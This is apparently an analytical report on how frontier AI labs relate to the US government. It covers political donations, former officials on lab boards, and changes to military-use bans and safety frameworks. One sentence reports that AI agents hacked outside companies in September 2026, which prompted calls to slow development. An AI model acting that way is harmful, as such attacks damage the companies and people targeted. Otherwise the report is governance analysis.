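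The arrangement lasts only if officials consistently treat friends better than critics, since otherwise labs gain nothing by staying silent. Labs therefore watch what happens to critics, and officials can watch whether other companies defend a critic. Tangermann reported that when Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a supply-chain designation, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, Amazon and Apple wrote to him in protest. A joint letter makes it harder for officials to single out any one signatory.

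There is also a legal reason to leave such things unsaid. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that taking a campaign contribution amounts to extortion under federal law only if the official explicitly promises something in return.

If such a bargain exists, three things should follow:

- Critics fare worse than similar companies that keep quiet.
- Labs soften their public positions before officials make a discretionary decision.
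- Favours depend more on a lab's relationship with officials than on the merits of its case.

### Political money

Much of the labs' political money has come from their leaders rather than from the companies themselves.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Groups supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024 | About $290m |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump group | $25m |
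| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Trump's inauguration fund | $1m |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Trump's inauguration fund | $1m |
| Google | Trump's inauguration fund | $1m |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation | $20m |

Brockman is the largest single donor to MAGA Inc., according to *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026). Meta also gave money for Trump's new White House ballroom.

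These gifts are consistent with a bargain, but people also give to politicians they agree with. Brockman has separately funded a campaign group that opposes strict state AI rules, which suggests that he wanted the policy as well as the president's favour. Anthropic also spends money to influence policy, but the $20 million it gave in February 2026 went to a cause the White House disliked.

### Whether critics fare worse

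In October 2025 Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy based on fear-mongering. He meant that the company exaggerated AI's dangers to win rules that smaller rivals could not meet. He also accused it of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" by supporting state laws. At a congressional hearing in April 2026, Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". Kahn found that officials had not attacked any other technology company in this way.

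Sacks probably believed what he said, though. He had made the same charge against leading labs on his podcast in 2023, before he held office. JD Vance, now the vice president, warned in July 2024 that early regulation could entrench the big companies. Even if nobody in Washington expected praise or donations, Anthropic's support for state laws would have annoyed both men.

The White House did not invite Amodei to the dinner in September 2025 or to join the president's state visit to Britain that month. Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025) describes the executives at the dinner taking turns to praise Trump. But the exclusion was far from complete, since Amodei appeared with Trump at an energy event in Pennsylvania that summer and joined him on a trip to Japan in the autumn.

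September 2026 offers a cleaner comparison because several labs' leaders took a similar position at about the same time. After AI agents hacked outside companies, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all called for slowing AI development. A memo then circulated in the White House that attacked effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk, and named Amodei as one of the people who built its network. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Trump's allies were targeting him as the face of AI "doomerism".

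If criticism alone had provoked Trump's allies, they should have gone after all four men, though Amodei had been warning longer and more loudly than the others. The memo's author was an outside political adviser with no power to deny anyone a licence, and Anthropic denies belonging to the movement. The episode is good evidence that Trump's allies were hostile to Amodei in particular, but it does not show that any agency acted on that hostility.

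Praise from industry leaders has not always spared their companies from scrutiny. A week after the 2025 dinner, the FTC ordered Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, among others, to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. Anthropic was not on the list, probably because it does not sell such a product, so its absence is little evidence of how the FTC treats critics.

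### Whether labs soften before decisions

Zuckerberg had good reason to fear Trump's second term. Trump had called Facebook "an enemy of the people" and threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he tried to swing the 2024 election. Meta also faced a federal antitrust trial in April 2025. That January, 13 days before the inauguration, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme. It also added Dana White, a sports executive and friend of Trump, to its board.

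The timing is what we would expect if there were a bargain. But Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been politically biased, and in 2024 he had complained about pressure from the Biden administration to remove posts. He may have wanted the change anyway and seen the election as a good moment to make it.

On 21 January 2025, Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Trump promised to use an emergency declaration to help them build power plants. The next day Altman, who had criticised Trump in 2016, wrote that watching the president more carefully had changed his perspective. A shared interest could explain this as well as an unwritten bargain could, since Trump wanted investment to announce and OpenAI wanted electricity.

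Anthropic did the opposite of what was predicted. In June 2026 it proposed fines based on a company's global revenue to back up Amodei's call for a government power to block models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown weeks before the company publicly filed to sell shares, as PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted. By mid-October Anthropic was promoting its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, according to a Politico report that Lansing (2026) cites in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*.

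Anthropic did soften its manner. In October 2025, after Sacks's attacks, Amodei wrote that the company agreed with Vance about AI's benefits and harms. After the Pentagon dispute, it hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm close to Trump's circle. During the export-control talks in June, Amodei let colleagues take over the negotiations.

Anthropic may have had more to lose by changing its policies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation from the right, told Kahn that a shift might alienate Anthropic's employees and the consumers who had moved to Claude after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. This raises K in the yield rule. It also means that Anthropic's steadiness doesn't prove it acted purely on principle, because a reputation for refusing to bend helps it recruit and sell.

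### Whether favours depend on the relationship

Trump's opinion of Anthropic changed several times in 2026. In February he called it a "Radical Left AI company". In April, after White House officials met its executives, he said they would get along "just fine", according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic, White House Patch Relationship As Mythos Shakes Up Status Quo*. In June, after he met Amodei at the G7 summit, an interviewer asked whether Amodei and the company threatened national security. Trump replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe", as Burg (2026) reported in *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat*. By September he was mocking Amodei online as a "perfect little angel".

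A technical judgement about Claude would not change like that. In June, Trump explained that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" after the Commerce Department's order, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). This can be read as a reward for obedience or as a fair response to a company that had quickly dealt with a security problem.

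Official decisions changed much less than the president's attitude. The interview aired on 19 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the last of its controls only 11 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. The Pentagon's exclusion stayed in force throughout. Officials may have been deciding on the merits, or each department may have had its own dispute with the company.

Meta is the best evidence that courting Trump does not guarantee regulatory leniency. Despite Zuckerberg's efforts to please him, the FTC took its antitrust case against Meta to trial in April 2025, lost in November and then appealed. Despite Google's gift, the Justice Department repeated its demand in March 2025 that a court make Google sell its Chrome browser. The same filing helped Anthropic by dropping an earlier demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies.

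These cases had been running for years, and many states had joined the one against Google, so the president could not easily have ended them. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson was also an outspoken critic of big technology companies. Courting the administration might work better on decisions that attract less attention, such as the order in which officials process permit applications.

xAI has been both friend and enemy. In June 2025, during a quarrel over a spending bill, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk had spent more than any other donor to elect him. Five weeks later the Pentagon signed its AI agreement with xAI anyway. The threat fits a bargain very well, but the contract does not.

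Companies have also changed the president's mind, as they did over the May draft of his order on testing new models (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). This makes it harder to say who is rewarding whom. In an August 2026 call, Zuckerberg told Trump that he opposed a national AI regulator, an idea Hassabis promoted. The call did not end the proposal, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg privately told Trump he opposes the White House’s* (2026).

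Six weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord that the industry liked better, joined by Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of their directors review the results. The idea came out of a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before, as reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

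On the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology. The companies avoided binding rules for the moment, and the president could tell worried voters that he had acted. This looks like an exchange of favours, but Trump already opposed restrictions, so the companies may have needed only to give him a convenient way to do what he wanted. Anthropic's signature and Amodei's private dinner with Trump beforehand count against the idea that officials shut critics out.

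### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic told potential shareholders that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists what the company fears: investigations, selective use of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas. The prospectus does not name Trump, but it mentions an FTC inquiry and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

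The warning is weak evidence that officials will retaliate. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one. Risks fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic complains that regulators have used its own disclosures as grounds to scrutinize it more closely than less open competitors. Officials may have done so without any ill will toward the company, since a report that a model is dangerous is a good reason to examine it. Even so, a lab that expects this scrutiny may disclose less.

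Anthropic wrote that it had contributed to political causes and spoken out on AI policy, and that it would likely continue to do both. These plans are more informative than its stated fears, because a company about to sell shares would normally want to reassure investors who worry about a hostile president.

Those investors will have little power to change Anthropic's position. According to its prospectus, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors. Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock.

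### How to tell a bargain from agreement

Praise and donations are weak evidence of an unwritten bargain because they are likely with or without one. Suppose a lab in such a bargain has a 90 percent chance of praising the president, and a lab that simply agrees with him has an 80 percent chance. If the two explanations start out equally likely, praise raises the probability of a bargain from 50 percent to only 53 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

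A lab's public support for a policy is stronger evidence of a bargain when the policy hurts the lab. If a lab in a bargain would back such a policy 30 percent of the time, and other labs 3 percent of the time, seeing a lab do so would raise the chance of a bargain to 91 percent. None of the cases above provides such strong evidence, because data centres, light regulation and weaker state laws all suit the labs that supported them.

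Records of official decisions would help too. If the Commerce Department took 60 days to license one lab's chips for a Gulf data centre and 180 days to license a critic's identical chips for the same country, the gap would be hard to explain on the merits. An email telling staff to hold an application until a lab withdrew its support for a state bill would prove that the delay was political in that case. No such email or comparison of licensing times by lab is public.

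The next change of president, due in January 2029, will be another test. A lab that sincerely agrees with Trump's AI policy should keep defending it under a successor who rejects it. If several labs adopt the new president's views within weeks, while their commercial interests stay the same, the case for an unwritten bargain will look much stronger.

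## Former officials on boards and advisory councils

Labs also recruit people who used to run the agencies they deal with. A retired general on a lab's board may know which of the Pentagon's threats are serious, and may find military work more normal than the lab's researchers do, but he cannot cancel a contract or refuse an export licence. His influence on the lab depends partly on what his seat lets him decide.

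### Who sits where

The best-known former government official at OpenAI is Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. OpenAI (2024) announced in June 2024 that he was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group. He also sits on OpenAI Group's board.

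In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He still works for the government as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests labs' models. He votes on the Foundation's board and sits on its safety committee, but he is only an observer on the Group's board.

Anthropic's board includes Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House. He joined in February 2026, two weeks before the company's break with the Pentagon.

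The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. One trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. According to Anthropic, he has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026. The other two trustees are Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government on defence, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

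Anthropic (2025) also announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025, with eleven members.

| Council member | Earlier government post |
|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Republican senator on the Intelligence Committee |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA |
| Richard Fontaine | Adviser to Senator John McCain, among other posts |
| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel |
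| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the nuclear weapons agency in the first Trump administration |
| Josh Hodges | National Security Council official in the first Trump administration, then adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the nuclear weapons agency under Biden |
| Mike Kuiken | Adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency |
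| Patrick Shanahan | Acting defence secretary in the first Trump administration |
| Jon Tester | Democratic senator who chaired the defence spending subcommittee |

Some members of Anthropic's council had other ties to government. Hodges and Kuiken sat on a commission that advises Congress on China, and Shanahan was a director of Leidos, a large defence contractor. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council at the time, according to New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government*.

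All the labs hire former officials as staff. Joel Meyer, who manages Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies, was a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, according to CSET's *Joel Meyer*. OpenAI hired Sasha Baker, a former senior Pentagon official, to lead its national security policy. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, was once a federal prosecutor. xAI's best connections probably come through SpaceX, which hired Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired general who once led the military's Northern Command.

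### What directors, trustees and advisers can decide

A director votes on the company's decisions and owes it a duty of loyalty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. Liddell could properly vote for an "any lawful use" clause because he thought it was good for Anthropic or for the public, but not as a favour to former colleagues.

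Nakasone's seats give him a say over model releases. OpenAI's safety committee can require fixes or a delay before a model is released, according to Inside Philanthropy. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the Foundation can halt a release altogether. The Foundation can also replace the Group's directors at any time. But Nakasone has only one vote, and most of his colleagues come from business or research.

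Trustees' power is less direct. If Fontaine had wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, he would have had to persuade the other trustees to replace directors, and the new directors would then have had to overrule or dismiss Amodei. The Trust also could not have formed a board majority in February 2026. Anthropic said that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority only in April, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

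The Trust soon lost its majority. One of the directors it had chosen resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei able to break a tie. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

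Existing trustees, not the government, choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. This makes it harder for the government to place someone in the role, though officials could still try to persuade a trustee they know.

The council cannot vote on anything, and Amodei can ignore its advice. Anthropic asked it to find national security uses for AI, deepen partnerships with the government and support the development of standards.

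### Four ways a former official could matter

Former officials can carry information in both directions between the government and a lab. Luber, for example, could explain to a lab how foreign hackers usually work without revealing a secret. He could also tell former colleagues what the lab's leaders worry about, which would help the state, especially if officials learned which penalty the lab feared most.

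The access that former officials provide mostly serves the lab. An agency head may take a call from a former senator within a day but leave a stranger waiting for weeks. A meeting lets the lab correct a mistake or make its case before officials have settled on a position, though it doesn't guarantee a favourable decision.

When a former official warns a lab about what the government will dislike, the warning can help both the lab and the government. Suppose complying with a demand would cost a lab $400 million, and a threatened penalty would cost it $1 billion. If the lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that officials will carry out the threat, its expected loss from refusing is $200 million, so it refuses. A former defence secretary then tells the board that 60 percent is more realistic. The expected loss rises to $600 million, so the lab complies. The lab avoids the larger expected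 loss, and the government gets what it wants without doing anything more. But an adviser who recognised a bluff would make the lab more willing to refuse, which would leave the state worse off.

Former officials can also change which projects seem normal, and this mainly serves the state. An adviser with thirty years in intelligence may see analyzing intercepted messages as routine, and colleagues who had doubts may come to agree. Emerson called this cost reduction. It lowers K, so the lab yields to smaller threats or without any threat.

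This kind of influence is hard to distinguish from a change the lab had already chosen. Anthropic was already working with the Pentagon when it announced the council. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, five months before Nakasone joined. In both cases, the lab probably recruited former officials because it already wanted government work. The officials did not start that work, though they may have expanded it later.

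### What research on the revolving door measures

Economists know most about the value of former officials' access to people in government. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had worked for members of Congress. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator brought in 24 percent less revenue. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger when the senator had held more senior posts.

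A lobbyist still knows how Congress works after a senator retires, so the loss of about a quarter of the lobbyists' revenue means clients must have been paying partly for access. But the lobbyists kept the rest, which suggests that clients also valued their expertise or their other contacts.

Politically connected directors can also affect which companies win government contracts. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examined large American companies around the 1994 elections, when Republicans took control of both houses of Congress. Companies whose directors had Republican ties won more government contracts afterwards, and those whose directors had Democratic ties won fewer.

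*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) reports that companies' share prices rose when they appointed former defence officials and when someone from the company took a senior Pentagon post. The rises show what investors expected, which may differ from what the companies later received.

These findings apply only partly to frontier labs. A lobbyist's revenue depends on what clients will pay, and clients may pay for access that never changes a decision. A lab also deals with many agencies at once, so one friendly senator matters less to it than to a company that wants a single clause in a bill. But two of the patterns probably hold for labs too: a connection loses value when the contact loses office, and ties to the losing party can hurt.

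A bigger difficulty is that all three studies measure what companies gain from the government, whereas leverage is about what the government gains from companies. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) comes closer to measuring the government's gain. It found that financial firms became less risky after hiring former regulators. The new staff may have taught the firms what regulators wanted, or firms that had already decided to be more careful may have hired former regulators to help them.

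### From labs and investors into government

People also move from industry into government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the president's AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to work on AI policy in the White House. Elon Musk led the administration's cost-cutting effort for about four months of 2025 while he owned xAI. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief.

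Officials recruited from the AI industry could make the government's leverage more effective. An official who has worked at a lab knows which permits it needs urgently and which threats its staff would not take seriously. But an official who has invested in one lab may also want to harm its rivals, in which case government pressure on them would serve a private interest.

Federal ethics rules address some of these conflicts:

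- Officials may not work on a matter that affects their own finances unless they sell the investment or get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers.
- For one year, new officials should normally stay out of matters in which their former employer is a party. President Biden's ethics pledge extended this to two years for political appointees, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.
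- Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally handled. Senior officials also have to wait at least a year before contacting their old agency on a company's behalf.
- Retired generals and admirals may not lobby the Pentagon for one or two years, depending on their rank.

The rule on former employers oddly leaves out their competitors. Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic for CAISI in January and sells all her shares. She should not test Anthropic's next model without permission until the following January, but she could test OpenAI's in her first week.

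Christiano's arrangement is stricter. The OpenAI Foundation says that while he is at CAISI, he will stay out of everything related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also prevents CAISI from using one of its best-known experts for its main job. He can still bring OpenAI's safety committee a general understanding of how government testers think.

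The rules for people leaving government mainly restrict them from using their contacts to get a new employer access to officials. Nakasone retired in early 2024 and joined OpenAI's board within months. He could not lobby the Pentagon until 2026, but he could attend board meetings and explain how generals think about AI. Lobbyists have to list their earlier senior government posts on a form filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, as a firm working for Anthropic did, but a director who never lobbies doesn't have to file one. These rules do little to stop former officials from giving a lab warnings or changing what people there consider normal.

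### Anthropic's connections in the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic had an unusually large group of former officials on its board and advisory council, including four from the first Trump administration. If such people gave the government strong influence over a lab, Anthropic should have been one of the easiest labs to influence. Yet it refused the Pentagon's terms, while xAI, which had no comparable council, accepted them.

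The connections did not protect Anthropic either. Shanahan had run the Pentagon, and Hegseth designated the company anyway. Two council members had led the nuclear weapons agency, which still ordered Anthropic to stop work.

Some former officials did defend the company. Hodges told Fox News that Anthropic was "putting America first" and that cutting it off "over vibes" would hand China a win. A letter to the leaders of Congress's armed services committees, posted with the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), expressed "serious concern" about the designation.

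Fontaine's think tank, CNAS, held a discussion of the dispute on 10 March. Its executive vice president, Paul Scharre, called the designation contradictory because the Pentagon had used Anthropic's tools in operations in Iran, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). Scharre may well have held this view regardless of whom Fontaine was advising.

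None of this had changed the Pentagon's position by the autumn. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was divided over Anthropic. Retired officials had little chance of persuading the Pentagon if the Commerce Secretary could not.

Some of Anthropic's connections may have hurt the company. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, had worked on President Obama's National Security Council and shared an article in 2020 with the hashtag "#DumpTrump". Her promotion in March 2026 drew attacks from conservatives, including Katie Miller, the wife of the White House adviser Stephen Miller. Fox News then listed other employees who had worked for Democrats, though it also named several Republicans. This fits what Goldman and colleagues found, that ties to the losing party can hurt a company, but Anthropic's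 critics had many other complaints.

The dispute is a hard test, because advisers may influence small decisions more than a public fight about principles. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use in the months after it formed the council, and nobody has published what the members advised. They may have encouraged those concessions, or told Amodei that the Pentagon was bluffing. The penalty might also have been worse without the council.

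Anthropic seems to have decided that it needed different connections. After the break, it hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm that offers the kind of access whose value Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reported that in August the company also made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar gave up his seat as one of the Trust's independent trustees to join the management that the Trust is supposed to oversee.

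## Changes in safety rules and research priorities

Between January 2024 and August 2026, frontier labs lifted bans on military work, built separate models for security agencies, tried to make their chatbots politically neutral and weakened some of their promises about dangerous models. Government business explains the military changes well but does little to explain the weaker promises, which the labs made mainly in response to their rivals and to the difficulty of acting alone.

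The table grades each change as "caused", "hastened" or only "accompanied" by government ties. A change was caused by them if the lab would probably not have made it without government customers or partners. It was hastened if the lab would probably have made it anyway, but later or on a smaller scale. All other changes were only accompanied by government ties. A lab may loosen a rule just to win a new customer, so "caused" does not mean that officials demanded anything.

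| Change | Date | Lab's stated reason | Other likely motive | Government ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its military ban | January 2024 | Clarity, and national security projects | Defence sales | Caused |
| Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI | Rivals had already moved | Hastened |
| Anthropic offers Claude Gov | By March 2025 | Needs of national security users | Sales | Caused |
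| OpenAI loosens its safety framework | April 2025 | Rivals may release risky models first | Competition | Accompanied |
| OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of political bias | October and November 2025 | Users' trust | Appeal to both parties' voters | Hastened |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | February 2026 | Unclear tests, no federal rules, limits of acting alone | Competition | Accompanied |
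| OpenAI publishes national security principles | July 2026 | New capabilities and threats | Staff and public trust | Caused |
| OpenAI starts rewriting its safety framework | August 2026 | A model's hacking ability and a security breach | Reputation | Accompanied |
| Anthropic builds a nuclear-risk classifier | 2025 | Preventing misuse | Reputation | Caused |
| Labs expand cyber-defence work | 2026 | Helping defenders | Sales to companies | Hastened |

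### Bans on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then removed the words "military and warfare" without announcing it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new policy still prohibited using OpenAI's service to develop or use weapons.

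OpenAI first said it changed the policy to make it clearer and more readable. It later told Army Technology that the old policy left unclear whether its existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software counted as "military". OpenAI therefore changed the rule to fit government work it was already doing.

OpenAI removed the whole ban when it could have written an exception for cyber defence. This opened a much larger market, which also suited Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Nobody has reported that an official asked for the change. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy emphasised legality over safety. Two years later, Anthropic made much the same objection to the "any lawful use" clause.

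Google's pledge dated from 2018, when employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. It then published a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, about two weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025).

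In *Responsible AI*, a post explaining the new principles, Google cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. OpenAI had dropped its ban a year earlier, and in November 2024 Meta, which gives its Llama models away, had exempted American defence agencies and contractors from its own ban. Google would probably have followed its rivals under any president, but it made the change within two weeks of an inauguration, and a wish to please the new president may have affected the timing.

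In the same post, Google said it would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or only general-purpose technology. Its decisions in 2026 fit this distinction. Google left the Pentagon's drone-swarm competition, which would have required building something for a weapon, and then sold the Pentagon access to its ordinary Gemini models. The Next Web doubted that the distinction means much on classified networks, where Google can't see what the models do.

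Staff protest also did Google less harm than it once had. Fortune reported that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the Gemini deal and that management went ahead anyway. K in the yield rule had fallen since 2018, so a smaller reward was enough to get Google to yield.

### OpenAI's national security principles

OpenAI set out more detailed rules in July 2026. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes how the company prepared them with David Kris, a national security expert, and held listening sessions for its staff. OpenAI published the rules while it was expanding its work with the United States and its allies, and it would have had little need for them without that work.

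OpenAI's July principles are looser on weapons than its earlier public statement. In February, the company listed "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. The July principles instead rule out systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters".

If a commander authorised a drone to attack only tanks inside a ten-kilometre square for two hours, the February red line, read literally, would forbid OpenAI's model from directing that drone. The July principles might allow it, because a human chose the type of target, the area and the time limit. OpenAI says that a person need not approve "every discrete system action", and that it does not categorically exclude targeting or offensive operations, though targeting gets closer scrutiny.

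OpenAI says the two documents are consistent. The contract it signed in February already prohibited less than the red line did, since it forbade directing autonomous weapons only where another rule required human control. The principles may therefore have brought the company's public position closer to the terms it had already accepted. They also include limits that the Pentagon did not need, such as a ban on using AI to infer people's sensitive traits and then disadvantage them.

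The principles also cover police work. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) had already prohibited all customers from automating high-stakes decisions in law enforcement or national security without human review.

### How Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude

Anthropic kept its ordinary rules and made a separate product, Claude Gov, for the government. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on commercial Claude: training, software that monitors for harmful use, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker versions of at least the last two, and Anthropic tailors it to handle requests the commercial model might refuse.

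An intelligence analyst might ask Claude for code that exploits a flaw in a foreign army's network. The software that screens requests to commercial Claude might block this one because it looks the same as a criminal's. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon permits the analyst's request, and Claude Gov's monitoring cannot stop it.

Anthropic changed these rules to win and serve customers, not under threat. Security agencies were using Claude Gov months before the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". According to Sriram, the company said in its lawsuit that it had loosened many of its standard restrictions to accommodate national security work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei presented it as an achievement that Anthropic was the first lab to supply custom models to national security customers.

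OpenAI said it would not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and it criticised other labs for relying on usage policies after reducing their technical safeguards. Axios reported that Google promised to adjust its safety settings on request. All three labs earn a small share of their revenue from the Pentagon, so dependence doesn't explain why their concessions differed so much. None of these arrangements is known to have loosened the rules for ordinary users.

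### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order requiring language models the government buys to be "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. A developer may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The government's budget office turned this into contract terms in December after holding listening sessions with industry, according to Government Executive (2025). Vought (2025) told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to include the conditions in every new order for a language model and, where feasible, to add them to existing contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirement on to its purchasing staff in May.

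A purchasing condition can affect a model's behaviour in several steps. The lab has to give the agency its usage policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report biased answers. The agency can also ask how the lab trained the model, what its filters block and how it scored on bias tests. If an official asks for arguments about a tax bill and gets three detailed paragraphs for one side but a few bullet points for the other, the official can report it, and the agency can ask the lab to correct the problem. If the lab refuses, the agency can end the contract for default.

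The lab could make that correction for the government alone, for example by adding an instruction only to federal users' copies. The guidance mentions customisable instructions of this kind. It also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them.

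Yet OpenAI and Anthropic reported changes to the products they offer the public. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT's models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased from different political positions. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. Bias was rare to begin with, as OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of it.

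A month later, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and checked whether they helped both sides equally. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the scores for even-handedness were:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97 percent
- Grok 4: 96 percent
- Claude Opus 4.1: 95 percent
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94 percent
- GPT-5: 89 percent
- Llama 4: 66 percent

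Claude did the grading, but GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of even-handedness 92 percent of the time.

Neither company mentioned the order, but news reports did. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) presented OpenAI's results alongside the order, and *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke" AI.

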